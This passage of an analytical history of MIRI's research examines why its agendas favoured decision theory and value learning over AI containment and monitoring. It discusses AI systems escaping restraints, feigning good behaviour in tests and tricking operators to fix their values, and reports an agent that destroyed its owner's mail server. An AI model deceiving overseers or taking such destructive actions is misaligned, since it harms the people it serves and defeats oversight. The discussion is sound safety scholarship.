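The decision also fits awkwardly with the doctrine. If safety depends on a machine's goals, the question of what those goals should be ought to be near the top of the list. The institute preferred mathematics to philosophy, so it put off part of that question as too vague. The doctrine can explain why the leaders looked for problems about goals, but not why they chose self-reference and logic over human values.

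The workshops the institute held to carry out the plan show one way that happened. MIRI's *2013 in Review* describes five of them. At the first, in April, 12 people tried to solve as many open problems as they could, partly to find out which ones could be solved. They made the most progress on logic, cooperation between programs and self-modification. Of the four later workshops, one was about decision theory and three were about the limits of logical knowledge and agents that reason about themselves. In all, 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics.

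At the end of the year the institute had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Its research programme depended on visitors, many of them mathematicians, who came for a week or so and needed problems they could start on quickly. Questions about the meaning of human welfare would have been a poor fit for such short visits. Work on how to isolate a program might have suited them quite well, but it would have required people with different training.

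### What the institute published

MIRI estimated that its published Friendly AI research progressed about as much in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. In the earlier period, MIRI had produced a few non-technical works (including *Creating Friendly AI*), some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers. In 2013 it produced five papers and seven technical reports.

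The comparison is subjective and covers only public work. MIRI added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in the earlier years than the whole institute made in 2013, counting his unpublished work. So some of the apparent leap came from writing more of the work up. The papers' subjects are easier to compare than the progress they made. Of the 12 technical papers and reports from 2013, one was mainly about values and 11 were about decision theory, logic or self-reference.

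"Friendly AI research" is a poor category for judging whether MIRI neglected restraints, because its definition leaves most of them out. A fairer count has to include MIRI's strategic and expository work. Elsewhere in the same self-review, MIRI listed four papers it had published itself, four aimed at journals and four book chapters. Their topics included forecasting, arms races, algorithmic progress and selecting embryos for higher intelligence.

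*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) shared the institute's aim, although its title sounds the closest to work on restraints. Its abstract rejects proposals to limit the harm from AIs by constraining their behaviour, and calls for a science of safety engineering based on what people value. Fox was a research associate at the institute and Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville. The institute counted the paper in its output for 2013.

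Restraints featured more in MIRI's less formal work. MIRI reported publishing 23 blog analyses and 16 interviews with experts in 2013. They included an analysis of transparency in systems where failure can kill, a short piece on the mindset of security professionals and an interview with the computer scientist Greg Morrisett about secure and reliable systems. The staff were evidently curious about the subject and willing to learn from people who knew it, but they did not make it a research problem of their own.

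MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) announced that the institute would keep reducing outreach and strategic research and put more into its technical agenda. MIRI hoped to raise $1.7 million that year to support the agenda. Its leaders regarded the new focus as tested, because the workshops had produced results on many fronts and AI researchers had begun to ask for a list of technical problems. This was a fair test of whether mathematicians could make progress, but it could not show whether their theorems would make an advanced AI safer.

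The institute also planned to leave outreach mainly to research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The same organisations would do most of the strategic research. The plan did not assign containment or monitoring to anyone.

### The agenda of 2014

At the end of that year the institute published the list of problems that outsiders had been asking for. Soares and Fallenstein wrote it for researchers and called it an agenda for work that people could begin at once. Its three parts, on highly reliable agents, error tolerance and value specification, contain 15 named problems.

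Eight of the 15 belong to the part on reliable agents:

- Two are about realistic world-models. One of them asks how an agent can find the things its goals refer to in whatever model it learns. If its goal is to make diamond, and the goal defines diamond by its atoms, the agent must still recognise diamond when it starts describing the world in terms of quantum physics.
- Two are about decision theory, and ask what it means to say that an agent "could" have done something else when its program allows only one action.
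- Two are about logical uncertainty, and one of them asks which probabilities a reasoner should start from.
- Two are about Vingean reflection. The agent cannot work out in advance everything a cleverer successor will do, and well-known results in logic make it hard for the agent to prove that reasoning like its own is sound.

Another four concern values. They are how to build models of the world in which goals keep their meaning, how to notice what the training data leave ambiguous, how to infer people's preferences from a model of them, and what to do when unsure which moral claims are true. The remaining three concern error tolerance. They are how an agent could reason as though its own design might be dangerously flawed, how to design a utility function that switches on demand without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch, and how to give an agent an incentive to have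 little impact on the world.

Value specification is thus only about a quarter of an agenda that rests on the importance of goals. Soares and Fallenstein said they divided the agenda this way because reliable agent design had produced the most questions that people could already work on. They did not say agent design was the most important part.

The two researchers defended such abstract work with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because one move does not necessarily follow from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches a branching tree of possible moves. Nobody could run that program in full, but engineers could learn from it what they were trying to approximate with their practical shortcuts. The researchers wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. The analogy is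 a good argument for theory, but not against studying restraints, since someone could look for a theory of those too.

#### Whether containment would have met the criteria

The omission of containment can be checked against the four selection criteria. Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress. To study containment, a team in 2014 could have built isolated systems, attacked them and recorded how they failed. They called a problem focused if solving it would help with aligned systems in particular and not just with AI in general. Containment does rather well on this criterion, since improving it does not make an AI more capable. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like generic AI research, and that a more intuitive list might put greater emphasis on constraint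 or value learning.

They also wanted problems that people could not safely hand over to earlier AI systems. Their example was error tolerance, because an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers should not be trusted to solve it. The same must hold for containment, since nobody should ask an AI to design the system that confines it.

The remaining requirement is that a problem be uncrowded. Computer security was a busy field, so the authors might have excluded containment for the same reason they gave for excluding program verification, but they did not say so.

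Containment therefore met three of the criteria and may have met all four. But Soares and Fallenstein said that restricting the actions of a superintelligent agent might be quite difficult, referring again to the circuit that became a makeshift radio. They concluded that researchers must learn to design agents with no incentive to escape, manipulate or deceive in the first place. This is the goals-not-restraints doctrine, stated in a technical planning document, and it leads directly to the problems of error tolerance. A few paragraphs later they granted that research into "reliable containment mechanisms" could also prove fruitful, but they did not formulate a research problem about it.

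Soares and Fallenstein argued that good behaviour in trials, however extensive, is not enough unless researchers also understand why the system should go on behaving well outside them. In a post that August, MIRI (2014) had pointed out that people would want to use a general AI in an ever wider range of settings, which makes it hard to construct a valid test in a sandbox, a closed environment for trying out software. Both arguments would apply even to a harmless system that made no attempt to outwit its guards but met conditions its testers had not thought of. They are good reasons to distrust a passed test, but also reasons to study how tests fail.

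### A second agenda, and the whole record in numbers

In 2016 the institute added an agenda for machine learning, the method of training programs on data. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a research page from late 2017 or after, describes this agenda as focused on error tolerance and the older one as focused on high reliability. The question about error tolerance is the corrigibility question applied to advanced learning systems. The new agenda brought the institute closer to the systems that companies were building, but it still sought safety in a system's goals rather than in restraints.

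On the same page, MIRI said it concentrated on AI designs that people can understand, such as precisely specified decision algorithms, so that they can see why a system behaves as it does. Monitoring has much the same purpose, but MIRI hoped to achieve it by choosing a transparent design at the start. That approach does not help anyone who has to inspect an opaque system someone else built.

The table sorts the entries in the three problem lists, along with the 24 papers, reports and chapters from 2013 and the nine papers on the later research page. It excludes the strategic plans because they do not divide research into separate problems.

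| Subject | Programme page, about 2007 | Muehlhauser's catalogue, about 2011 | Publications of 2013 | Agenda of 2014 | Research page, 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value specification | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Decision theory and reasoning | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Containment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring and testing | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy | 0 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
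| Building AI, tools and other | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 29 | 24 | 15 | 9 |

Each entry is under the subject that best fits its title or stated purpose, though some could go elsewhere. All four evaluation projects on the programme page count as testing, although only one tests ethical behaviour and the others test ability. The provably correct operating system and a related programming language are under tools, but counting them as containment would add two to the containment row. The low-impact problem of 2014 is under error tolerance because it works through the agent's incentives, although its effect would resemble that of a box. The paper by Yampolskiy and Fox is under value specification because of its abstract. In the 2014 agenda, finding the objects of a goal in a model of the world could count as a problem about values, and building such models could count as one about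 reasoning. Swapping the two would leave the totals unchanged.

None of these changes would alter the general picture. Without the entries on strategy and on building AI, the programme page has 12 entries, four of them on testing, and the catalogue has 17, one of them on containment. The 2013 publications have 16 and the 2014 agenda has 15, and all of these are about goals, reasoning or error tolerance.

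The institute's research narrowed from a varied list of topics to mathematics, dropping the tests, the software tools, the plans to build an AI and much of the strategic work. Containment had hardly featured to begin with. The doctrine could explain why containment was nearly always missing, but the narrowing must have come from things that changed, such as Goertzel's departure, the growth of other organisations and the success of the first workshops. The counts are not enough to tell whether mathematics remained because of the doctrine or because the institute recruited mathematicians, since either would have produced much the same list in 2014.

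## Research on what an AI should value

If an AI's safety depends on what it wants, somebody has to work out what it should want. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm described the task as making a machine want what people want before it outgrows their control, and warned that those wants are hard to specify. They set aside reinforcement learners, programs whose only goal is to maximize a numerical reward, because such a program might seize control of the reward signal. Instead, they considered a utility function that rates states of the world.

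That leaves the question of which states it should rate highly, and how a machine could come to have such a function.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B. Fred thinks it is in box A and asks for that box. Handing him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky called the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition", and he wanted an AI to work out the volition of everyone alive.

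He gave no algorithm, but the procedure he described goes roughly like this:

1. The AI builds a model of each living person, in as much detail as the later steps need.
2. It predicts what each of them would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up alongside everyone else.
3. It judges how far to trust each prediction. "Spread" means that the answer is unpredictable, "muddle" that the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to that person today.
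4. It looks for wishes on which many of the predictions strongly agree. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
5. It acts on those wishes, and demands more agreement before it steers towards a particular future than before it prevents one.
6. It asks what procedure people would want in place of this one, and if it finds an answer, it replaces itself.

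Yudkowsky included the last step because he expected programmers to make moral mistakes. He guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong, and a machine with a fixed list would enforce those errors forever.

Although this was a proposal about goals, it included restraints. A young AI that found people's wishes too chaotic to predict was supposed to call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could stop the process but not adjust it, since adjusting it would amount to taking over the world. He wasn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and thought it would be hard to set one up safely. He wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write.

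He acknowledged that he had left other questions open. The essay described what he wanted but not how to build it. He did not know whether people's wishes would agree on anything, and if they didn't, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and harmlessly. He saw a real possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out in the design, because programmers who did so would be putting their own judgement above everyone else's. A model accurate enough to predict a person might also be a conscious person, and banning such models might bias the predictions. He left this problem unresolved and told readers to ask him again in a year.

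The hardest objection to Yudkowsky's scheme is that it would give people a reason to fight over its definitions, which was one of the things he had designed it to avoid. "Knew more" and "thought faster" can each mean several things, and he accepted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final answers. He was content with any definition that produced a good place to live, but people who disagree about what makes a place good would want different definitions.

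### Why short lists of goals fail

The institute's writers rejected the easier plan of writing a few good principles into the machine. They called their argument against it the complexity of value. *Complexity of value*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about alignment, divides the argument into three claims.

The first claim is that it takes many independent facts to describe what people value. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. Someone who asks an AI for worthwhile happiness might get simple learning programs receiving high rewards. If they correct the request, the AI might offer a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another correction, a person in a simulated world with imaginary friends. Each correction adds something that the earlier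 ones did not imply.

The second claim is that no short formula generates all of these facts. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, about 1 in 10²⁴, because saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. However, the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which can produce a good deal of pattern. Philosophers' repeated failure to reduce all value to one principle, such as pleasure, is probably better evidence.

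The third claim is that value is fragile, so an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95%. Yudkowsky defended this in a blog post, *What is human morals and metamorals?* He imagined a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

In the comments, readers disputed both the second and third claims. One pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue used a scoring function with 8,000 parts, but anyone who lost them could rebuild something equivalent from the single aim of winning at chess. Perhaps people's many values are similar details that serve something simpler. Another reader answered that a Deep Blue with feelings about those 8,000 parts would not care what its programmers had wanted, and that people are in the same position with regard to evolution. This reply seems right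 about what people want, but it doesn't show that an AI could never infer the details from a shorter description.

A third commenter accepted that relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single AI gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. Among competitors of similar strength, no single goal would prevail everywhere. The fragility argument therefore depends partly on the belief that one AI would suddenly jump ahead of the rest.

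In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) attributed the failure of simple goals to optimisation. A system that maximises a score ignores whatever the score leaves out, and will push those things to extremes if that raises the score at all. His main example came from Hibbard, who in 2001 suggested training a program to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, then building an AI to produce as much of it as possible. The program would also recognise happiness in a mechanical doll. If a doll weighs 70 grams, the material in one 70-kilogram adult could make 1,000 of them, raising the score from 1 to 1,000. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

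Patching the goal doesn't help much. If the programmers require real humans, the system may drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Soares objected that each patch closes one route while the system keeps looking for others. The institute's writers made the same objection to confining an AI in a box, and it applies here because a prohibition written into a utility function is also a kind of restraint.

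The argument doesn't settle how much an AI needs to know about human values to do a limited job. A commenter on the Arbital page thought it obvious that nobody was ready to commit to a fixed statement of what people want, and doubted that the exact complexity of human values mattered in practice. The reply was that it matters if even small tasks, such as painting all cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, require much of the information about human values. If small tasks require little of it, developers could build useful AIs long before anyone solves the general problem, and would have more time to study that problem.

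### An agent that is unsure of its goals

Soares noted that programmers can train a program to recognise cats in a video from labelled examples, even though nobody can write down a rule that picks them out. A machine might learn values in a similarly indirect way.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put this into mathematical form. His agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as it observes the world. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible future history of its own actions and observations. It weighs each history by how likely its next action makes it, and rates it with the probabilities that the candidates would have if that history came about. In symbols,

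EU(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

where *a* is an action and *h* a complete history. The outer sum runs over histories, and the inner one over the candidate utility functions U.

Suppose the evidence gives candidate U₁ a probability of 0.6 and candidate U₂ a probability of 0.4, and the agent can act boldly or cautiously.

| Action | Score under U₁ | Score under U₂ | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
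| Bold | 10 | −100 | −34 |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bold action averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34, so the agent chooses caution, even though it thinks U₁, which favours boldness, is more likely. It would act boldly only if it were at least about 95% sure of U₁. Its caution comes entirely from doubt about its own goals, not from confinement or threats.

The agent also has a reason to ask people what they want. If it could find out which candidate was correct before acting, it would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points, so an answer is worth up to 3.6 points to it. An agent that is certain of its utility function gains nothing by asking whether that function is right.

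This is the doctrine at its most attractive, but the good behaviour depends on choices that somebody has to make before the agent starts.

If freedom matters but neither candidate utility function, U₁ or U₂, gives it any weight, averaging the two will not protect it. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, listed how to choose the candidates and their starting probabilities as a topic readers might pursue.

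A utility function compares outcomes, and its units are arbitrary. Dividing every U₂ score by 20 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the bold action now averages 4 and the cautious one 2.48, so the agent acts boldly. Soares mentioned early toy models of agents that are unsure which utility function is the true one, and observed that the difficulties strongly resemble those of combining votes. Eckersley, who was outside the institute, drew on impossibility theorems from ethics in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* and likewise argued that utility functions cause problems when several aims matter and nobody can reduce them to one another.

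Imagine that the agent learns from an operator who sometimes calls its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner tries to hear the word as often as possible, while a value learner treats it as evidence about what to value. Suppose the value learner can trick the operator into endorsing U₁. If its rule for linking evidence to values counts any endorsement as proof, U₁ has a probability of 1 after the trick, and the bold action scores 10, more than the 7.6 the agent expects from asking honestly. If the rule gives a tricked endorsement no weight, the probability stays at 0.6 and the agent gains nothing from the trick.

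Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some kinds of agent have this motive to interfere with how they acquire their values, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Telling the agent never to influence its operator does not work because, as Soares pointed out, even asking a question influences the person who answers it.

Soares identified a related problem with evidence that people supply in good faith. In an old story about machine learning, a program was trained to detect tanks hidden in photographs of woods. It failed on new photographs because the ones with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Someone who trains a machine to value happiness using examples of happy people could make a similar mistake by not including a smiling doll labelled as worthless. Soares wanted the machine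 to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it might spend weeks asking about irrelevant details, such as wind patterns and hills, before asking whether people need brains.

### Goals that refer to things the agent no longer believes in

Even a correct goal can lose its meaning when an agent's model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the institute's Peter de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that had learned classical physics and wanted to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to things that are not in its new model.

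De Blanc used "ontology" to mean an agent's picture of what the world contains. One way to keep a goal meaningful when the agent's theories change is to define it by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same. He found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world itself, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may manipulate them.

His own method translates the goal. For each state *n* in the new model, the agent works out how probable it is that each old state *o* corresponds to it, then averages the old utilities:

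U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U_old(o)

Here φ(o | n) is the probability that new state *n* corresponds to old state *o*. To find these probabilities, the agent also needs a translation from old states to new ones. It looks for the pair of translations that makes the two models match most closely, both in how actions change the state and in what the sensors would report. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and used a program to search for the pair with the smallest total divergence.

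He tested it on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal carried over as intended, with a utility of 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else.

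This is an easy case, because the goal is at a place the agent can recognise. If the original goal had been to stand in the second position, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5. Whether standing in the middle is half as good depends on why the programmer chose the second position, and that reason can't be inferred from the corridor's structure. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, said it would take too much computation for large models, and hoped to draw others to the problem.

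Soares used the diamond-making AI from the 2014 agenda to show what might happen if nobody solves the problem of keeping an AI's goal meaningful when its theory of physics changes. If the AI can't find any carbon atoms in its new physics, it rates every outcome under that theory the same. Even if it gives the new theory a probability of 99.9%, all its decisions then depend on the remaining 0.1% chance that the old atoms exist. The AI would keep acting, but for the sake of a world that almost certainly isn't real.

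### Why work on values stayed small after 2013

Value specification follows most directly from the doctrine, yet it took up only about a quarter of the 2014 agenda. One reason is that the institute's writers had never treated the content of the goals as the main difficulty. In 2004 Yudkowsky called the definition of Friendliness a life-or-death problem, but "not *the* life-or-death problem". He thought it was harder to design a goal framework that would not accidentally wipe out humanity, whatever its designers intended.

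He also worried that arguments about values were too enjoyable. He allowed only donors to speculate on the institute's mailing list about what an AI based on Coherent Extrapolated Volition would do. A donor could argue for 48 hours after giving $10, for a month after giving $50, or until the Singularity after giving $1,000. Technical discussion and criticism of the proposal remained free. The sums look like a joke, but the policy probably didn't encourage people to specialise in the subject.

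This early ranking can't explain all the research that followed. In the same list, Yudkowsky described keeping a goal stable in a self-modifying system as relatively straightforward in theory, but the institute's mathematicians later spent much of their effort on that problem. The order of work must have changed as they learned more about where the obstacles were.

Soares gave a more practical reason. He thought an AI that models its operators and acts on their intentions was "critical in the long run, but hard to make immediate research progress upon". He also thought inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique that infers what someone wants from what they do, captured only part of the problem. Suppose an operator asks the AI to hide a friend who is in danger. The AI could abandon the friend, report that all is well and spend what it saved on the operator, who would see a better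 result and never learn the truth.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition looked even less like a research project. An AI that searches for arguments to improve people's moral views might find some that are false but irresistible, and people who had heard those arguments could not reliably label them as false. *The Value Learning Problem* was the sixth of the six papers supporting the agenda, and the post announcing it described it as "some early thoughts".

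The count also makes the subject look smaller than it was, because research on values could soon lead to topics that the agenda listed under other headings. Soares thought solving de Blanc's problem would probably require a better understanding of how machines build models with several levels of detail. He also needed an agent that would not delete the part of itself that learns values, which is a corrigibility problem.

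These reasons suggest that researchers favoured topics that were both important under the doctrine and tractable. The doctrine treated values as very important, but few questions about them were ready for mathematicians. Containment had questions that people could start on, but the doctrine gave it little importance. Decision theory and the logic of self-reference met both criteria. Researchers with a taste for mathematics would have favoured the same topics, so this pattern cannot rule out that explanation, although taste alone does not explain why they would pass over the mathematics of confinement.

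Soares was concerned with values but also saw a need for restraints. He wanted operators to be able to read the system's world-model and decision procedure so they could monitor it for deception, even if its goals seemed sound. He also called testing essential for catching early bugs, but not enough, since an AI might feign good behaviour. He proposed no research on monitoring in that paper. He concluded that other precautions could prevent disaster, but only value learning could bring success.

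### Values in present-day AI systems

Developers of language models have largely taken the indirect route. People, or other AI models, compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some companies also publish descriptions of the character they intend. Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution, sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Such a document is much longer than a list of commandments, and it relies on what the model has learned about what people mean by words such as "honest".

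That knowledge removes part of the difficulty that the institute's writers described, because the developers don't have to define every term. But the model may not act on that knowledge. Soares observed that people use contraceptives even though they understand that sex evolved for reproduction.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that went wrong while apparently trying to respect several values at once. It had to obey its owner but was also keeping a secret for someone else, and it dealt with the conflict by destroying its own mail server. It could have asked the other person to change their password, and it failed to see that its owner would lose the use of the email too. The researchers attributed this to a lack of common sense and compared it with the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a machine to work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

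The incident is a single case, so it does not show how often such failures happen. It is also weak evidence that training had failed to instil the values, since both obedience and secrecy seem to have influenced what the agent did. The agent lacked a sensible way to weigh them and a good grasp of the consequences. The company that supplies an agent and the person who owns it both shape its decisions, and the researchers could not say who is responsible when the resulting values conflict.

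## Research on decision theory and self-modifying agents

An AI with good goals can still do harm after it rewrites itself. Even if it copies its goals correctly, it may change how it chooses between actions, which is why the institute took up decision theory. The AI also needs a sound way to check the new version. Without one, it must either accept the risk of each rewrite or stop improving itself.

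Soares and Fallenstein argued for studying both decision theory and self-modifying agents in the 2014 agenda. Existing decision theories seemed to them strong enough to support a system smarter than people, but they thought such a system might systematically act badly even if its goals matched human interests. They also argued that if an AI becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how correctly the original version reasoned about the changes.

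### Newcomb's problem

Much of the institute's work on choice starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. An agent finds a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take B alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in B only if she expected the agent to take B alone.

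Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Learning that one had left A behind would be very good news, because the predictor probably foresaw it:

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If q is the probability that B is full, the sums are:

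- B alone: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so a causal agent takes both. The predictor expects this and leaves B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theory differ in how they treat P(o | a) in the formula for expected utility. An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the prediction, while a causal agent counts only what the action causes.

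The predictor only has to be more than 50.05% accurate for people who take one box to do better on average than people who take both.

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but some reply that the game simply rewards irrational people. One can always invent such a game. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a predictor who pays only people who follow the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt the rule for that reason. They argued that Newcomb's game is fair because its predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

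Evidential theory also has a case that counts against it, the smoking lesion. In this thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, an evidential agent would value abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values as in the problem with the boxes. It would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a condition it cannot change, whereas a causal agent would smoke.

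Some evidential theorists answer that the agent can already feel its craving, so it learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that this defense works for a version of the theory in the smoking case, but pointed out that an agent following the same version takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Why a causal agent would change itself

Before the predictor studies it, a causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take only box B, because the commitment causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. This raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound. The same agent would refuse to bind itself never to smoke, because that commitment would not prevent the cancer. Yudkowsky used this contrast in 2010 to argue that the two problems must differ in some way that matters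 to a decision, even though the expected-value calculations look alike.

A person can't easily rewrite the way he makes decisions, but an AI with access to its own code could. If a predictor examined the AI on Monday and the AI rewrote itself on Tuesday, the change would come too late to influence Monday's prediction. By causal reasoning, the new version should still take both boxes in Monday's game but leave box A behind in any game with a later predictor. Designers who had carefully checked the original decision rule would find the AI using a different one, which depends on when the prediction was made.

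This danger is less serious than it may sound. The rewritten agent has the same goals as before and will probably be better at achieving them. If those goals are good, people may benefit. The rewrite is mainly a problem for designers who want to prove something about the AI's later behaviour, because their proof was about the original program, which no longer exists. The institute's leaders wanted such proofs because they expected a very long series of rewrites.

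### Timeless, functional and updateless theories

Yudkowsky's remedy was timeless decision theory, which he set out in a 2010 paper for the institute. He suggested that an agent should treat its decision as the answer to a calculation that may also be going on elsewhere. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other, so someone who sees the answer on one knows the answer on the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the agent should choose as if it were also settling what the model does, and it therefore takes one box. The lesion problem contains no such model, so the agent smokes.

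Yudkowsky and Soares later restated and extended this idea as functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome. They illustrated it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, knowing that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because this earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, and both end up with $1,000. A functional agent cooperates because it reasons that it and its twin must reach the same conclusion.

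| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's boxes | takes both | takes B alone | takes B alone |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | abstains | smokes |
| Promise to a rescuer | breaks it | breaks it | keeps it |

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a puzzle about a promise. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but is good at reading faces. An agent following causal decision theory would refuse to pay once safe, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An agent following evidential decision theory would also refuse, because it already knows it has been rescued. The driver foresees this and leaves either agent in the desert. An agent following functional decision theory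 would pay, even though nobody could force it to. This is suggestive for anyone worried about an AI that has escaped its restraints. But the agent keeps its promise only because it wants the ride and the driver can predict whether it will pay. An AI whose operators couldn't predict its behavior would not have this reason to keep a promise.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, had meanwhile proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on the subject. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned which situation it was in. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explained the difference with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100,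 but only if it would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. A causal or evidential agent refuses, because paying is now a pure loss. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45.

Such an agent can still use evidence, despite what the name may suggest. Suppose the coin may be biased and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega pays according to what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay only if that estimate is below 10 in 11. It ignores the tosses only if Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen.

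Dai's original version had a fault, which he corrected in 2010. It chose the best response to each observation separately. Imagine an agent that must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of having pressed it and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red looks better, and it may settle for $5. The corrected version chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, all at once:

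- original version: for each observation, pick the action with the highest expected utility
- corrected version: pick the policy with the highest expected utility

Both use the probabilities the agent had at the start. The corrected version presses green twice, but no realistic machine could work out in advance what to do in every situation it might meet.

Functional and updateless theories also share an unsolved problem. A functional agent needs to know which other processes would change along with its own decision. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a program counts as an identical copy of an agent if it uses the same method in a different programming language, or matches the agent's choices only 98% of the time. The theory gives clear answers in thought experiments about twins and predictors because they specify which processes change together.

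### What these theories could contribute to safety

If an AI had no reason to abandon its decision theory, designers could check that one theory and expect the AI to keep it when rewriting itself. This matters most to someone who believes that safety must come from an AI's goals rather than from restraints, and who expects that nobody will be able to supervise the later rewrites.

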